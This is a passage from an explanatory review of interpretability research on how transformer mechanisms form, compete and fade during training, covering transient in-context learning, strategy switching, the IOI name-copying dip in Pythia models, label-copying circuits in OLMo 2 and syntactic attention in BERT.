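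Researchers could test this directly by ablating head 4.6 at each public Pythia checkpoint shortly before 30 billion tokens and recording which heads respond. If the heads that respond most are the ones that copy names later, self-repair probably helped determine which heads took over. If other heads were already copying names in normal operation before head 4.6 began to weaken, there was little loss for self-repair to compensate for.

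## When one strategy replaces another

Sometimes the algorithm a model uses changes during training. The best-known example is grokking, which researchers saw in small transformers that learned modular addition, in which, as on a clock, 9 + 5 = 2. As Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) recount in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, these models first memorize the sums in their training set. Much later, they also get unseen sums right by using an internal algorithm for addition.

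In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered such a model and divided its training into three phases. First the model memorized the training sums. Then it formed a general circuit for addition while still relying heavily on memorized answers. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in the last phase, when training removed the memorized solution. The model already got the training sums right by the end of the first phase, so its accuracy on them didn't reveal the later changes.

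In grokking a general method replaces a narrow one. The opposite also happens.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning means using information in the prompt to do a task, without changing the weights. In-weights learning means using information stored in the weights during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on a task that allows both. They used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence contained eight labeled characters, then a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight were the same character as the ninth, drawn by different people, so the model could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the label instead.

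To measure in-context learning, Singh and colleagues gave the characters new labels, 0 or 1, at random in each test sequence. Accuracy rose well above the 50% expected by chance and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. They trained for up to 50 million steps. An earlier study of the same task saw no decline in this setting, but it had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak.

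They then varied the model and the data:

- Making the model deeper had no consistent effect, but widening its residual stream slowed the decline.
- With more kinds of character, in-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly. With more drawings of each character it also peaked higher, but faded faster.
- When some characters were moderately more common than others, in-context learning appeared much later and then faded slowly. With a very uneven distribution it never appeared.
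- A penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline, at least for as long as the runs lasted. The penalty helped when it applied only to the MLPs or only to the network that encodes the images, but not when it applied only to the attention layers.

The last result suggests that memorized labels, which earlier research had located mainly in MLPs, compete with in-context learning for room in the model.

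### A smaller model and four tests

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a model small enough to analyse part by part. The model had two layers with eight attention heads each, a residual stream of 64 numbers and no MLPs. They rotated and flipped Omniglot characters to obtain 12,800 classes with 20 images each. Each sequence now contained two labelled characters and a third, the query, for the model to label. One of the labelled characters always belonged to the query's class.

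Suppose that, in training, character X always has the label 24, Y has 25 and Z has 31. With X as the query, the four tests look like this.

| Test | Context | Right answer | What the model must use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | The pairing in the context |
| In-weights | Y 25, Z 31 | 24 | The stored pairing, with no help from the context |
| Hybrid | Y 24, Z 31 | 24 | The stored pairing, with the right label available in the context |
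| Flip | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | The pairing in the context, against the stored one |

After in-context learning had faded, the model still needed the context. On the in-weights test it was right 0.08% of the time, even in a run 16 times as long as the main one. That is above the 0.008% expected from guessing among 12,800 labels, but still very low. On the hybrid test, which scores the choice between the two labels in the context, it was right 98.7% of the time. The final strategy therefore works only when the right label is somewhere in the context, but the label can be next to any character. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning, and a shorter name for it is "hybrid strategy".

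Both strategies were present from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences. In the flip test, the model mostly used in-context learning at first, then used both strategies about equally, and by the end nearly always gave the stored label. Both strategies lead to the same answer on training sequences, so the switch could only be detected with special tests. A study of one checkpoint from the middle of this period could find good evidence for either strategy.

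### How induction heads came to serve another strategy

In-context learning in this model relied on induction heads. Given "X 0, Y 1, X", a previous-token head in the first layer marks the label 0 as coming after X, and an induction head in the second layer finds that mark and copies the 0.

In the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the token before it. Singh and colleagues think these heads convert a label into something like a typical image of its class, so that the position of "24" comes to resemble an X, though they could not confirm this directly. If they are right, the second-layer heads can still find the position that matches the query and copy its label, but the match now depends on what the model has stored about the label instead of on the neighbouring character.

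The researchers tested this by combining layers from different checkpoints, a larger version of the single-head transplants described earlier. They first gave every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training. After the flat stretch at the start of the run, the test scores followed their original course, so changes in the second layer after that point had hardly affected them. They then combined the first layer from one checkpoint with the second layers of later ones. The scores stayed at the level of the chosen checkpoint, so the switch came from changes in the first layer.

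Ablations at the end of training show that the second layer depends heavily on the first. When Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, which help determine where its heads attend, accuracy on the hybrid test fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Removing the contribution to the values, which determine what the heads copy, lowered it to 59.3%. The model uses both layers for the hybrid strategy, even though a model with only one layer can learn it.

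Here a new algorithm replaced the old one, but half of the old one's components remained. In the IOI circuit of Pythia 160M, by contrast, heads changed while the algorithm seemed to stay the same.

The result also shows that a head's score can change because of a change in the layer below. On the flip test, the second-layer heads first attended to the label that in-context learning requires and later to the other one. Someone who measured only these heads would wrongly conclude that the heads themselves had changed. Some of the induction heads that dropped out in Xu's study may have stopped passing the test for the same reason. Researchers could check by putting a head's weights from late in training into the early checkpoint. If the head still passes there, the change came from elsewhere in the model.

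### Why the losing strategy appears first

Singh and colleagues next asked why in-context learning appears at all if the hybrid strategy eventually replaces it. They trained a new model on sequences with reshuffled labels, a task that only in-context learning can solve. The model made little progress for a long time. When they gave the model the finished second layer from the original model and kept that layer fixed, it learned quickly. Developing the hybrid strategy therefore produces a layer that in-context learning also relies on.

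The finished second layer might have been useful only because the original model had once learned in context. To rule this out, the researchers trained another model entirely on sequences like those of the hybrid test, where in-context learning does not help. Second layers taken from this run between about 10 million and 32 million sequences still allowed a new model to learn in context, but earlier and later ones did not.

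Singh and colleagues also continued the hybrid-only run on the ordinary training data. In-context learning appeared briefly if they switched early and never appeared if they switched late, so it has to form before the hybrid strategy is complete. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

In-context learning came before the hybrid strategy but was not necessary for it. In another run, the researchers blocked in-context learning by preventing the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, and the hybrid strategy still developed on nearly the same schedule. Tracking the original run could not have shown this, because in-context learning preceded the hybrid strategy there.

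They also found three first-layer heads that in-context learning relied on. At checkpoints where in-context learning was strong, ablating these heads reduced it to chance. But when they retrained the model with the same heads disabled from the start, in-context learning still appeared, only slightly later. As with the invented IOI head earlier, ablating the heads and training without them gave different results.

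### A mathematical model of the race

Singh and colleagues reduced the competition to a small system that gradient descent can solve. It has four lists of numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The list *a* stands for the first-layer part of in-context learning and *d* for the first-layer part of the hybrid strategy. Both strategies share *b* and *c*, which stand for the second layer. With a subscript 0 for the target values, the errors of in-context learning and the hybrid strategy are

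*E*₁ = ‖*a*₀⊗*b*₀⊗*c*₀ − *a*⊗*b*⊗*c*‖²

*E*₂ = ‖*d*₀⊗*b*₀⊗*c*₀ − *d*⊗*b*⊗*c*‖²

and the loss is

*L* = (*E*₁ + μ) × *E*₂ + α‖*a*⊗*d*‖².

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are right. Because the loss multiplies the two strategies' errors, improving either strategy lowers it. The constant μ puts in-context learning at a disadvantage in the long run, because a loss of μ*E*₂ remains even when *E*₁ is zero, whereas a perfect hybrid strategy brings the product to zero. The last term penalizes keeping both *a* and *d*, because the first layer has limited capacity.

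In the simulations, μ and α were both 0.1. The lists *a*, *b* and *c* had 20 numbers each, while *d* had 160, which made it slower to learn, so in-context learning forms first. If *E*₂ is still 1 at that point, the product is about 0.1, and learning *d* can reduce the product further. As *d* approaches its target, *E*₂ approaches zero, and *a* no longer helps lower the loss. The last term then pushes *a* to zero, and in-context learning fades. Most of the 12 random starts followed this course, but some never got past the initial plateau.

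Singh and colleagues designed the equations to produce this pattern, so the match is weak evidence by itself. But they also used the equations to plan an experiment. With μ at zero, in-context learning stays and *d* shrinks to zero instead. The researchers therefore looked for what put in-context learning at a disadvantage in the real task. In-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid strategy matches a drawing to a fixed label. They changed the data so that the matching character in the context was the same image as the query.

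In-context learning then lasted in the two-layer model. It also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer model like those of 2023, though it had only partly faded by the end of the ordinary 12-layer run used for comparison.

Different random seeds changed when the switch happened but not its general course. Changes to the design had larger effects. Two-layer models with other ways of encoding position never developed in-context learning. In a version with MLPs and only five images per class, in-context learning faded and then returned. A strategy that has disappeared by the last checkpoint may therefore come back with more training.

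### A trade between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues offer a more general explanation for why a model can adopt one solution early in training and replace it later. They trained two-layer transformers on in-context linear regression. Each sequence has a hidden task, a list *t* of eight weights. The model is given examples in which *y* is the sum of eight inputs, each multiplied by its weight, plus noise, and it must predict the next *y*. Every training sequence uses one of *M* fixed tasks.

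There are two good ways to estimate *t*. Ridge regression works for any task:

*t̂* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*,

where *X* and *Y* contain the examples so far, σ² is the variance of the noise and *I* is the identity matrix. The other method takes a weighted average of the *M* training tasks:

*t̂* = Σ *wₘtₘ* / Σ *wₘ*, with *wₘ* = exp(−Σ (*y* − *tₘ*·*x*)² / 2σ²).

The memorizing method gives a large weight to each training task that fits the examples well. It has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks but does badly on new ones.

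The outcome depended on the number of tasks. With very few, the models memorized from the start. With 16 to 128, their loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as they memorized. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there. Runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended between these two outcomes.

Carroll and colleagues borrow their explanation from Bayesian statistics. After *n* samples, the cost of a solution is approximately

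*n*ℓ + λ log *n*,

where ℓ is its loss and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity as a kind of effective number of parameters. The solution with the lower cost is preferable. Suppose memorizing has a loss 0.01 lower than ridge regression but a λ 20 higher. At *n* = 1,000, memorizing saves 10 in loss but costs an extra 20 × 6.9 = 138 in complexity, so ridge regression wins. At *n* = 100,000, it saves 1,000 and costs only an extra 230, so memorizing wins. With more tasks, the difference in loss shrinks and memorizing becomes more complex, which delays the switch.

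Estimates from the trained transformers partly support this. The complexity of the memorizing models rose with *M* and overtook that of the ridge models at about the point where the temporary ridge solution began to appear. It unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, possibly because the transformers memorized incompletely.

However, the formula describes Bayesian inference, while transformers learn by gradient descent, so *n* corresponds only loosely to training time. The formula also predicts that ridge regression will always eventually be replaced, but with many tasks it never was. This trade-off also doesn't explain grokking, where the later solution is the simpler one. Carroll and colleagues think smaller terms that the formula leaves out might explain it.

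### One solution or two?

A change in behaviour doesn't prove that one circuit has replaced another. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found the same rise and fall in kernel machines, which can't build new circuits because their features are fixed and they learn only how much weight to give each one.

Turnbull and Simon analysed what these machines learn as a sum of polynomial terms, with the simpler terms learned first. With only the first terms, a machine predicts using the average of the training tasks. The third-degree terms then let it estimate the task from the examples, much as ridge regression does. Higher-degree terms pull the estimate towards particular training tasks. On this account, the general solution is approximately the memorizing solution without its complicated terms, so the machine generalizes only because it hasn't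 learned those terms yet.

The higher terms depend on how the training tasks deviate from a normal distribution, so removing those deviations should delay memorizing. Turnbull and Simon tested this in 12-layer transformers with 256 tasks. With ordinary tasks, the models generalized and then memorized. Reducing the fourth cumulant, one measure of deviation, to 30% of its usual size delayed memorizing, and with it set to zero, the models generalized for the whole run. The number of tasks was the same each time, so it can't be the only thing that determines when memorizing starts.

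Their theory covers only linear regression. It doesn't undermine the two-layer Omniglot result, where Singh and colleagues saw the first-layer heads change and traced the switch to those heads. But Carroll and colleagues relied mainly on their models' predictions and did not identify circuits, so their transformers may have kept developing one solution instead of replacing it.

### Semantic geometry that appears and then collapses

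Representations can also become organized early in training and lose that organization later. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input consists of an identification number, a shade and a kind of shape. For the input "768 dark-red small-circle", the correct output is the single token "red-circle". The two colours and four shapes make eight possible outputs.

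Nothing in the outputs themselves indicates that "red-circle" and "red-square" have anything in common. An established theory, neural collapse, predicts that training will eventually make the last-layer representations of all eight outputs equally far apart. Zhao and colleagues compared the similarities between representations with two patterns. In the semantic pattern, similarity depends on the number of shared attributes, so a red circle is closer to a red square than to a blue square. In the collapsed pattern, similarity depends only on whether the outputs are the same.

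After 30 passes through the 800 training examples, the similarities closely followed the semantic pattern. By 10,000 passes, they had moved towards the collapsed pattern. Larger models showed both patterns more strongly, so the early semantic structure wasn't a result of limited model capacity.

The same early structure appeared and then weakened both in a language with simple sentences and in one with nested phrases. In the nested language, the narrowest models kept more of it. Semantic structure sometimes remained visible in earlier layers, so its loss from the last layer doesn't mean the whole network has lost it.

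A much simpler model, which sums word representations and scales the result to a fixed length, showed the same transition without attention heads or multiple layers. Like the kernel machines, it shows that an early pattern can disappear without one circuit displacing another. Someone who examined only the last layer at the end of training could miss that the network had ever grouped inputs by colour and shape.

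### How far this applies to ordinary language models

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained on the same examples many times, and they leave open what happens when the data are always new. Language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times.

The Omniglot models of 2023 were also trained on mostly new sequences, because the characters could be combined in more than 10²⁷ ways. But the same characters and labels kept recurring, so the models had many chances to memorize them. Text is similar, since a long passage may occur once while a common word occurs millions of times. Text also has a large vocabulary and a very uneven distribution of words. In the Omniglot experiments, a large number of classes and a moderately uneven distribution both delayed the decline of in-context learning. Singh and colleagues suggested that this might be why nobody had reported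 such a decline in large language models.

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, looked for such a decline in models trained on ordinary text. They began with MultiBERTs, a set of models that learn to fill in missing words. In sentences such as "The dog is happy", they replaced the noun and adjective with random vectors that the model had never seen, and tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal representations which was the noun. Accuracy rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. When real words were swapped, as in "The happy is dog", the representations increasingly reflected each word's usual part of speech instead of its position in the sentence.

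Anand and colleagues gave Pythia 1.4B syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are" and compared the probabilities it assigned to Z and Y. When an unseen token stood for X, accuracy rose early in training and then fell below chance. When all three terms were ordinary letters, accuracy kept rising until it was nearly perfect. The model lost the ability to reason about an unfamiliar symbol while keeping the ability to complete a syllogism from its context.

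A model that can no longer handle unseen tokens may still have the mechanism. As training shapes the representations of real words, a random vector may become too unlike them for later layers to process. An experiment with GPT-2 Large fits this explanation. Anand and colleagues trained it for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors. Its accuracy on syllogisms with unseen tokens rose from 2% to 92.7%, while its accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. The quick recovery suggests that the model already had much of what it needed, although the extra training could also have built something new.

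A language model can also shift to a new strategy without losing the old one. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tracks attention heads in OLMo 2 7B that favour a copied answer over the correct one. Their direct contribution to the output peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion tokens and was below 0.10 by 336 billion. Yet ablating them had as large an effect at 1,049 billion tokens as at 168 billion, so they still influenced the answer after their direct contribution had shrunk. The evidence is weaker for the final model, where only one of two kinds of ablation had an effect distinguishable from that of ablating random heads.

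Fully trained language models also still use induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences only at chance level after all their induction heads were ablated. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. Each model was tested at a single checkpoint, so the heads may have done more earlier in training, but these models had not lost induction completely.

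The closest parallel in ordinary language models is the shift Yin and Steinhardt found from induction heads to function-vector heads. But induction heads remain useful in finished models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that both kinds of head help models use context, including standard models and those that gain layers during training or reuse them. The shift looks more like adding a second algorithm than removing the first, even if individual heads change from one to the other.

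## When the parts of a mechanism form at different times

A model can form one part of a mechanism before the rest, and during that period it may do worse than if it had no part of the mechanism. Pythia 160M goes through such a period on the IOI task. After about 4 billion tokens of pretraining, it is more likely to complete the IOI sentence with "John" than with the correct answer, "Mary".

Dahiya and Blondin compared the logits of the two names at successive checkpoints, so random guessing would be right half the time. Pythia 160M was right on 31.7% of the prompts at step 2,000, its lowest point, and on nearly all of them by the end of training. Pythia 410M fell to 29.3% at the same step, and Pythia 1B to 36.3% at step 1,000. Meanwhile, Pythia 160M kept getting better at predicting text in general, with its loss on a sample of its pretraining text falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14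 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000.

At the low point, the model gives "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%. On 98.7% of the prompts its top prediction is neither name, so it is not yet doing the task usefully. But a score so far below 50% means something in the model pushes it towards the repeated name.

### Scrambling the second "John"

To find out where in the sentence this push comes from, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at one word with random numbers of the same overall size, in layers 3 to 5 of Pythia 160M, and let the rest of the model run as usual. At step 2,000, scrambling the second "John" raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.167, so the model slightly favoured the right name. At the end of training, the same operation lowered the logit difference from +3.790 to −0.336.

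They also tried activations from a matching sentence in which a third person, such as Alice, gave the drink. The results were almost the same, +0.200 at step 2,000 and −0.333 at the end of training. The effect therefore comes from losing what the model had stored at the second "John", regardless of what replaces it.

The table gives the change in logit difference from scrambling each of four positions.

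| Position scrambled | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First "John" | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| "Mary" | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| The word after the first "John" | −0.82 | −4.45 |

The effect of scrambling a name changes direction between the two checkpoints only for the second "John". Scrambling the first "John" helps at both checkpoints, presumably because it hides the wrong answer, and scrambling "Mary" hurts at both because it hides the right one. The model can copy "John" from its second occurrence, but it can also use that occurrence as evidence that the name is repeated. The results suggest that copying matters more early in training and evidence of the repeat matters more later.

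Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the early model detects a match between the two mentions and gives a matching name an extra boost. They put the name in either position, both or neither. With an extra boost, two mentions of "John" should raise its logit by more than the sum of what each mention adds alone. In Pythia 160M, two mentions together added 1.05 less than the sum.

### Heads that copy the repeated name

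To find the components responsible, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of each attention head at the low point, one at a time. They selected the heads whose replacement made the right answer more likely and increased its lead over other names. These were 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M, 17 of 384 in Pythia 410M and 22 of 128 in Pythia 1B.

Heads chosen this way will look harmful on the prompts used to choose them, so the researchers fixed the list and tested it on other prompts. They replaced the heads' outputs at the end of the sentence with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. They averaged over many names because an output from a single sentence could have introduced a rival name. The logit difference rose by 0.80 in Pythia 160M, 0.29 in Pythia 410M and 0.38 in Pythia 1B.

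To check that these heads copy a name, the researchers replaced only the heads' value vectors at the first "John" with those from a sentence that had another name in that position. In Pythia 160M, the logit of "John" then fell by 2.0 and that of the other name rose by 2.3. Heads that simply favoured "John" would not have raised the other name's logit.

Dahiya and Blondin also compared the 21 heads with 200 sets of other heads from the same layers that attended to the names and wrote to the output in similar ways. On new prompts, replacing the 21 heads raised the logit difference by 1.09, while replacing any of the other sets changed it by at most 0.06. The evidence is weaker in Pythia 160M, a separately trained model they used because its checkpoints are closely spaced. There, replacing the selected heads raised the logit difference by 0.319, and replacing the best of the other sets raised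 it by 0.316.

### The head that comes later

By the end of training, head 8.9 in Pythia 160M lowers the logit of the repeated name. Replacing the head's output with an average at that point reduces the logit difference by 2.66, although the model still ranks the right name higher on 78% of the prompts. At step 2,000, the head hardly attends to the second "John" and has almost no direct effect on the logit of "John" (−0.03). The direct effect is −1.34 at step 3,000 and −6.22 at the end of training.

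After step 2,000, the head had to learn a different computation, not just produce a stronger output. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied its output by 16 at that step, accuracy rose only from 31.7% to 36.3%. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early model worked much better. The table shows the logit differences for the suppressing head in each of three models.

| Model | Low point | Low point with the final head | End of training | Share of the gap closed |
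|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | +3.79 | 35% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | +3.09 | 68% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | +3.23 | 41% |

For Pythia 160M, for example, the share is (0.85 + 0.75) / (3.79 + 0.75), or 35%. Accuracy rose to 69%, 89% and 81% in the three models. As a control, the researchers transplanted eight randomly chosen heads at once. This closed 11% of the gap in Pythia 410M and less in the other two, so the improvement doesn't come simply from using weights from late in training.

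The rest of the gap must come from other components. In Pythia 410M, Dahiya and Blondin added the final weights of eight heads that promote the right name, which raised the share from 68% to 88%.

Head 8.9, the suppressing head, also partly relies on the first MLP's response to the repeated name. Early in training, that response feeds a preference for the name, but later it helps the model reject it. When the researchers replaced the first MLP's output in the finished Pythia 160M with its output for a sentence without a repeated name, head 8.9's attention to the second "John" fell from 93% to 68%. At the low point, the same kind of replacement improves the model's answers. The signal reaches head 8.9 through other components, which the researchers did not identify.

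To compare the timing directly, they applied the same test to both groups of heads in the separately trained Pythia 160M. The copying heads were already harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint tested, so they may have become harmful before then. A group of 15 suppressing heads was first reliably helpful at step 6,000. The run's low point came between those two steps, at step 2,850.

### Other runs, models and tasks

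The dip recurs across training runs and sets of sentences. Dahiya and Blondin tested nine PolyPythias runs at 160 million parameters, three with a new seed for everything, three with only the data order changed and three with only the initial weights changed. Accuracy fell to between 14.7% and 36.3% in all nine, with an average low of 27.7%. Changing the second "John" to another name improved the logit difference in every run. They didn't look for copying heads in these runs, so the results support the dip and its dependence on the repeated name, but not the explanation in terms of heads.

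They found the dip in Pythia 160M with new names and new sentence patterns (34.2%), with 34 freely worded sentences (2.9%) and with two-token names (7.5%). The low scores on freely worded sentences suggest that the problem is, if anything, worse than the standard prompts show.

Two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained separately show the same order, with the first MLP affecting the answers before the head that suppresses the repeated name does. At step 1,500, both models favoured the repeated name over the correct one, with logit differences of −1.48 and −1.74. Replacing the first MLP's output improved these by 1.12 and 1.47, while replacing the head that would later suppress the repeated name (10.10 in one model and 10.7 in the other) changed almost nothing. By the end of training, either replacement made the answers much worse.

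In OLMo 1B, accuracy was 43.7% after 4 billion tokens. At that checkpoint, replacing the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.04, which is very small but reliably above zero. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered it by 5.14. Dahiya and Blondin tested only these two checkpoints, so OLMo may have had a deeper dip that they didn't see.

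They also tried other tasks:

- **Recalling a fact.** The prompt states the capitals of two countries and then asks for the first one again. Accuracy fell from 57% at step 512 to 8% at step 3,000 and rose to 92% by the end. A head that later lowers the score of the competing capital had almost no effect during the dip.
- **The greater-than task.** Replacing the model's internal representation of the starting year helped slightly at step 1,000 and did great harm at the end. Pythia 410M showed this reversal even though its accuracy was already 55% at the early checkpoint, so a signal can be harmful without pushing the model below chance.
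- **Subject–verb agreement.** Replacing the representation of the distracting noun had a small positive effect throughout training, and nothing reversed.

Dahiya and Blondin claim the full account, in which copying forms first and suppression later, only for the IOI task in Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B. They don't claim that GPT-2 or OLMo uses the same circuit, or that the copying heads they chose are the only ones. They also leave open why copying forms first.

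### Why copying might come first

Two explanations seem likely for why copying forms before suppression. Copying may have to come first because suppression is useless until the repeated name is a candidate for the model's prediction. Or copying may come first because it is so often right. Names recur constantly in ordinary text, so expecting them to recur usually improves the model's predictions.

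Dahiya and Blondin showed that the second explanation could work by training two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols. The answer was the last symbol in 90–98% of the sequences. In the rest, the first and last symbols were the same, and the answer was the middle one. All ten models fell below chance on these rarer sequences before they improved. In nine of them, disrupting the last symbol helped performance at one checkpoint and harmed it at the next. A common rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce a dip, at least in a task this simple.

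Another experiment trained eight-layer models on ordinary text mixed with IOI-like sequences. The table gives the main runs' accuracy on names that never appeared in the added sequences.

| Share of IOI-like sequences | Lowest accuracy after the start | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 90% |
| 15% | 47% | 91% |
| 30% | No dip | 76% |

With 300 prompts, a single score of 46% could easily be due to chance, but all three runs at 5% and at 15% showed a dip. The dip seems to depend on how common the exception is in training. Models that saw no IOI-like sequences never learned the task.

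None of this establishes what happened in Pythia. One test would be to delay the copying heads during training and check whether suppression is delayed too.

### Copying, withholding and retrieval in OLMo 2

A circuit for learning from examples also seems to form in steps. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied prompts that pair sentences with arbitrary labels. For example, complaints might have the label "bar" and compliments "foo", and the model must label a new complaint. They worked out the circuit in finished models of 3 to 4 billion parameters:

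1. Heads in the middle layers write the type of each sentence, such as "complaint", into the position of the label that follows it.
2. At the end of the prompt, reader heads look for labels whose stored type matches the new sentence, and copy them.
3. A separate signal reports whether any label has occurred twice. Without it, most of the readers' attention goes to the first token, and the model favours no label.

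The third part works as a gate. Most text contains no list of examples, so a model that always copied a label would usually be wrong.

Gao and Gao then tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 for three behaviours: copying a label that occurs twice, withholding an answer when every label occurs only once, and retrieving the label that fits the new sentence. They used thirty prompts for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
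|---|---|---|
| Copying | Present at the first checkpoint tested (21 billion tokens) | Present at the first checkpoint tested (42 billion) |
| Withholding | Appears between 315 and 839 billion | Present at 42 billion |
| Retrieval | Never appears, up to 4 trillion | Appears by 630 billion |

When every label occurred once, OLMo 2 1B still gave a label on 63%, 73% and 60% of the prompts at the first three checkpoints, but on only 13%, 3% and 17% at the last three. In OLMo 2 7B the share was already 17% at 42 billion tokens. Gao and Gao measured retrieval as the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. This difference stayed negative in the 1B model, between −3.5 and −0.5. In the 7B model it rose to +0.86 at 630 billion tokens, when 67% of the answers were correct, and was +0.72 at 3.9 trillion.

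The order of copying, withholding and retrieval is inferred from two models, because neither shows the whole sequence. The 1B model learns copying before withholding but never learns retrieval. The 7B model learns retrieval last, but it already had the other two when the tests began. The evidence for retrieval is also thin. The 7B model answered 20 of 30 prompts correctly (67%), and random guessing between two labels would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

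Gao and Gao say the circuit's dependencies require this order, and it makes sense that a model can't withhold a copied label before it can copy. But their experiments with small transformers show that retrieval doesn't require withholding. Six models trained from scratch on the labelling task learned to retrieve labels well but never developed a gate. The researchers then changed the training data so that retrieval failed whenever no label repeated. Four of five new models learned this version, and all four developed a gate. Whether withholding develops thus seems to depend on whether the training data penalize a model for answering too readily.

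The tests on OLMo 2 also show when behaviours appear in training, but the same behaviour can depend on different components in different models. In the finished 1B model, ablating the duplicate-token heads raised the share of prompts that received a label from 17% to 73%, so those heads were helping to suppress answers. In the finished 7B model, as an earlier section noted, ablating the duplicate-token heads had the opposite effect.

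### Attention to grammar before grammatical ability

In the IOI and labelling studies, researchers watched parts form in their natural order. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, interfered with that order during training. They used BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides.

In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may connect "nests" to "builds" and another may connect it to "ugly". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by finding the best head for each type of relation and counting how often its strongest attention linked the right pair of words. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and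 "These patients do respect himself", in which the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

They defined the start of a sudden change as the checkpoint *t* that maximizes

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

where *f* is the score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. Suppose accuracy is 55%, 56% and 70% at three checkpoints 5,000 steps apart. The value at the middle one is 14 − 1 = 13 points, so the curve bends sharply upward there.

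In three runs with different seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off, and BLiMP scores jumped afterwards. On some kinds of sentence, accuracy fell when the attention structure first appeared.

The order alone doesn't show that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure. Across 25 other BERT runs, those with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the quantity that training minimizes to

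*L* = *L*₀ + λ Σ γ,

where *L*₀ is the ordinary loss. For each pair of grammatically related words, γ adds the largest attention weights that any head gives in the two directions between them. A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it. They suppressed it throughout training in some runs and for only part of training in others. The table compares four treatments, each averaged over three seeds.

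| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |

Suppressing the structure for the first 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but the advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps, the last checkpoint analysed. The BLiMP scores did not differ reliably at either point. The suppression may still have produced a different model, because its predictions differed more from those of normal models than normal models with different seeds differed from each other.

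Under permanent suppression, the loss was still 0.21 higher at 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. The results support a weaker claim, since the suppressed models still chose the right sentence 62–67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The suppressed models also attended less to nearby words in general, perhaps because grammatically related words are often neighbours, and this could explain some of the damage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may affect something closely related to syntactic attention.

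The effect depended on how long the suppression lasted. The suppressed models began to improve in another way at around 6,000 steps, apparently by using words further from the gap. When the researchers removed the penalty well before this, syntactic attention formed normally or earlier than usual. When they removed it later, the jump was delayed and smaller, and after long enough suppression it did not happen at all. Scores at 100,000 steps were worst in the models whose penalty ended while the other strategy was forming.

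### Present, used and helpful

These studies date three different things. A part is present at a checkpoint if some test finds it there, such as a head that attends to the repeated name. The model uses the part if replacing it changes the answer by more than replacing comparable parts does. Whether the part helps depends on the direction of the change. For the IOI task, let

Δ = logit difference with the part replaced − normal logit difference.

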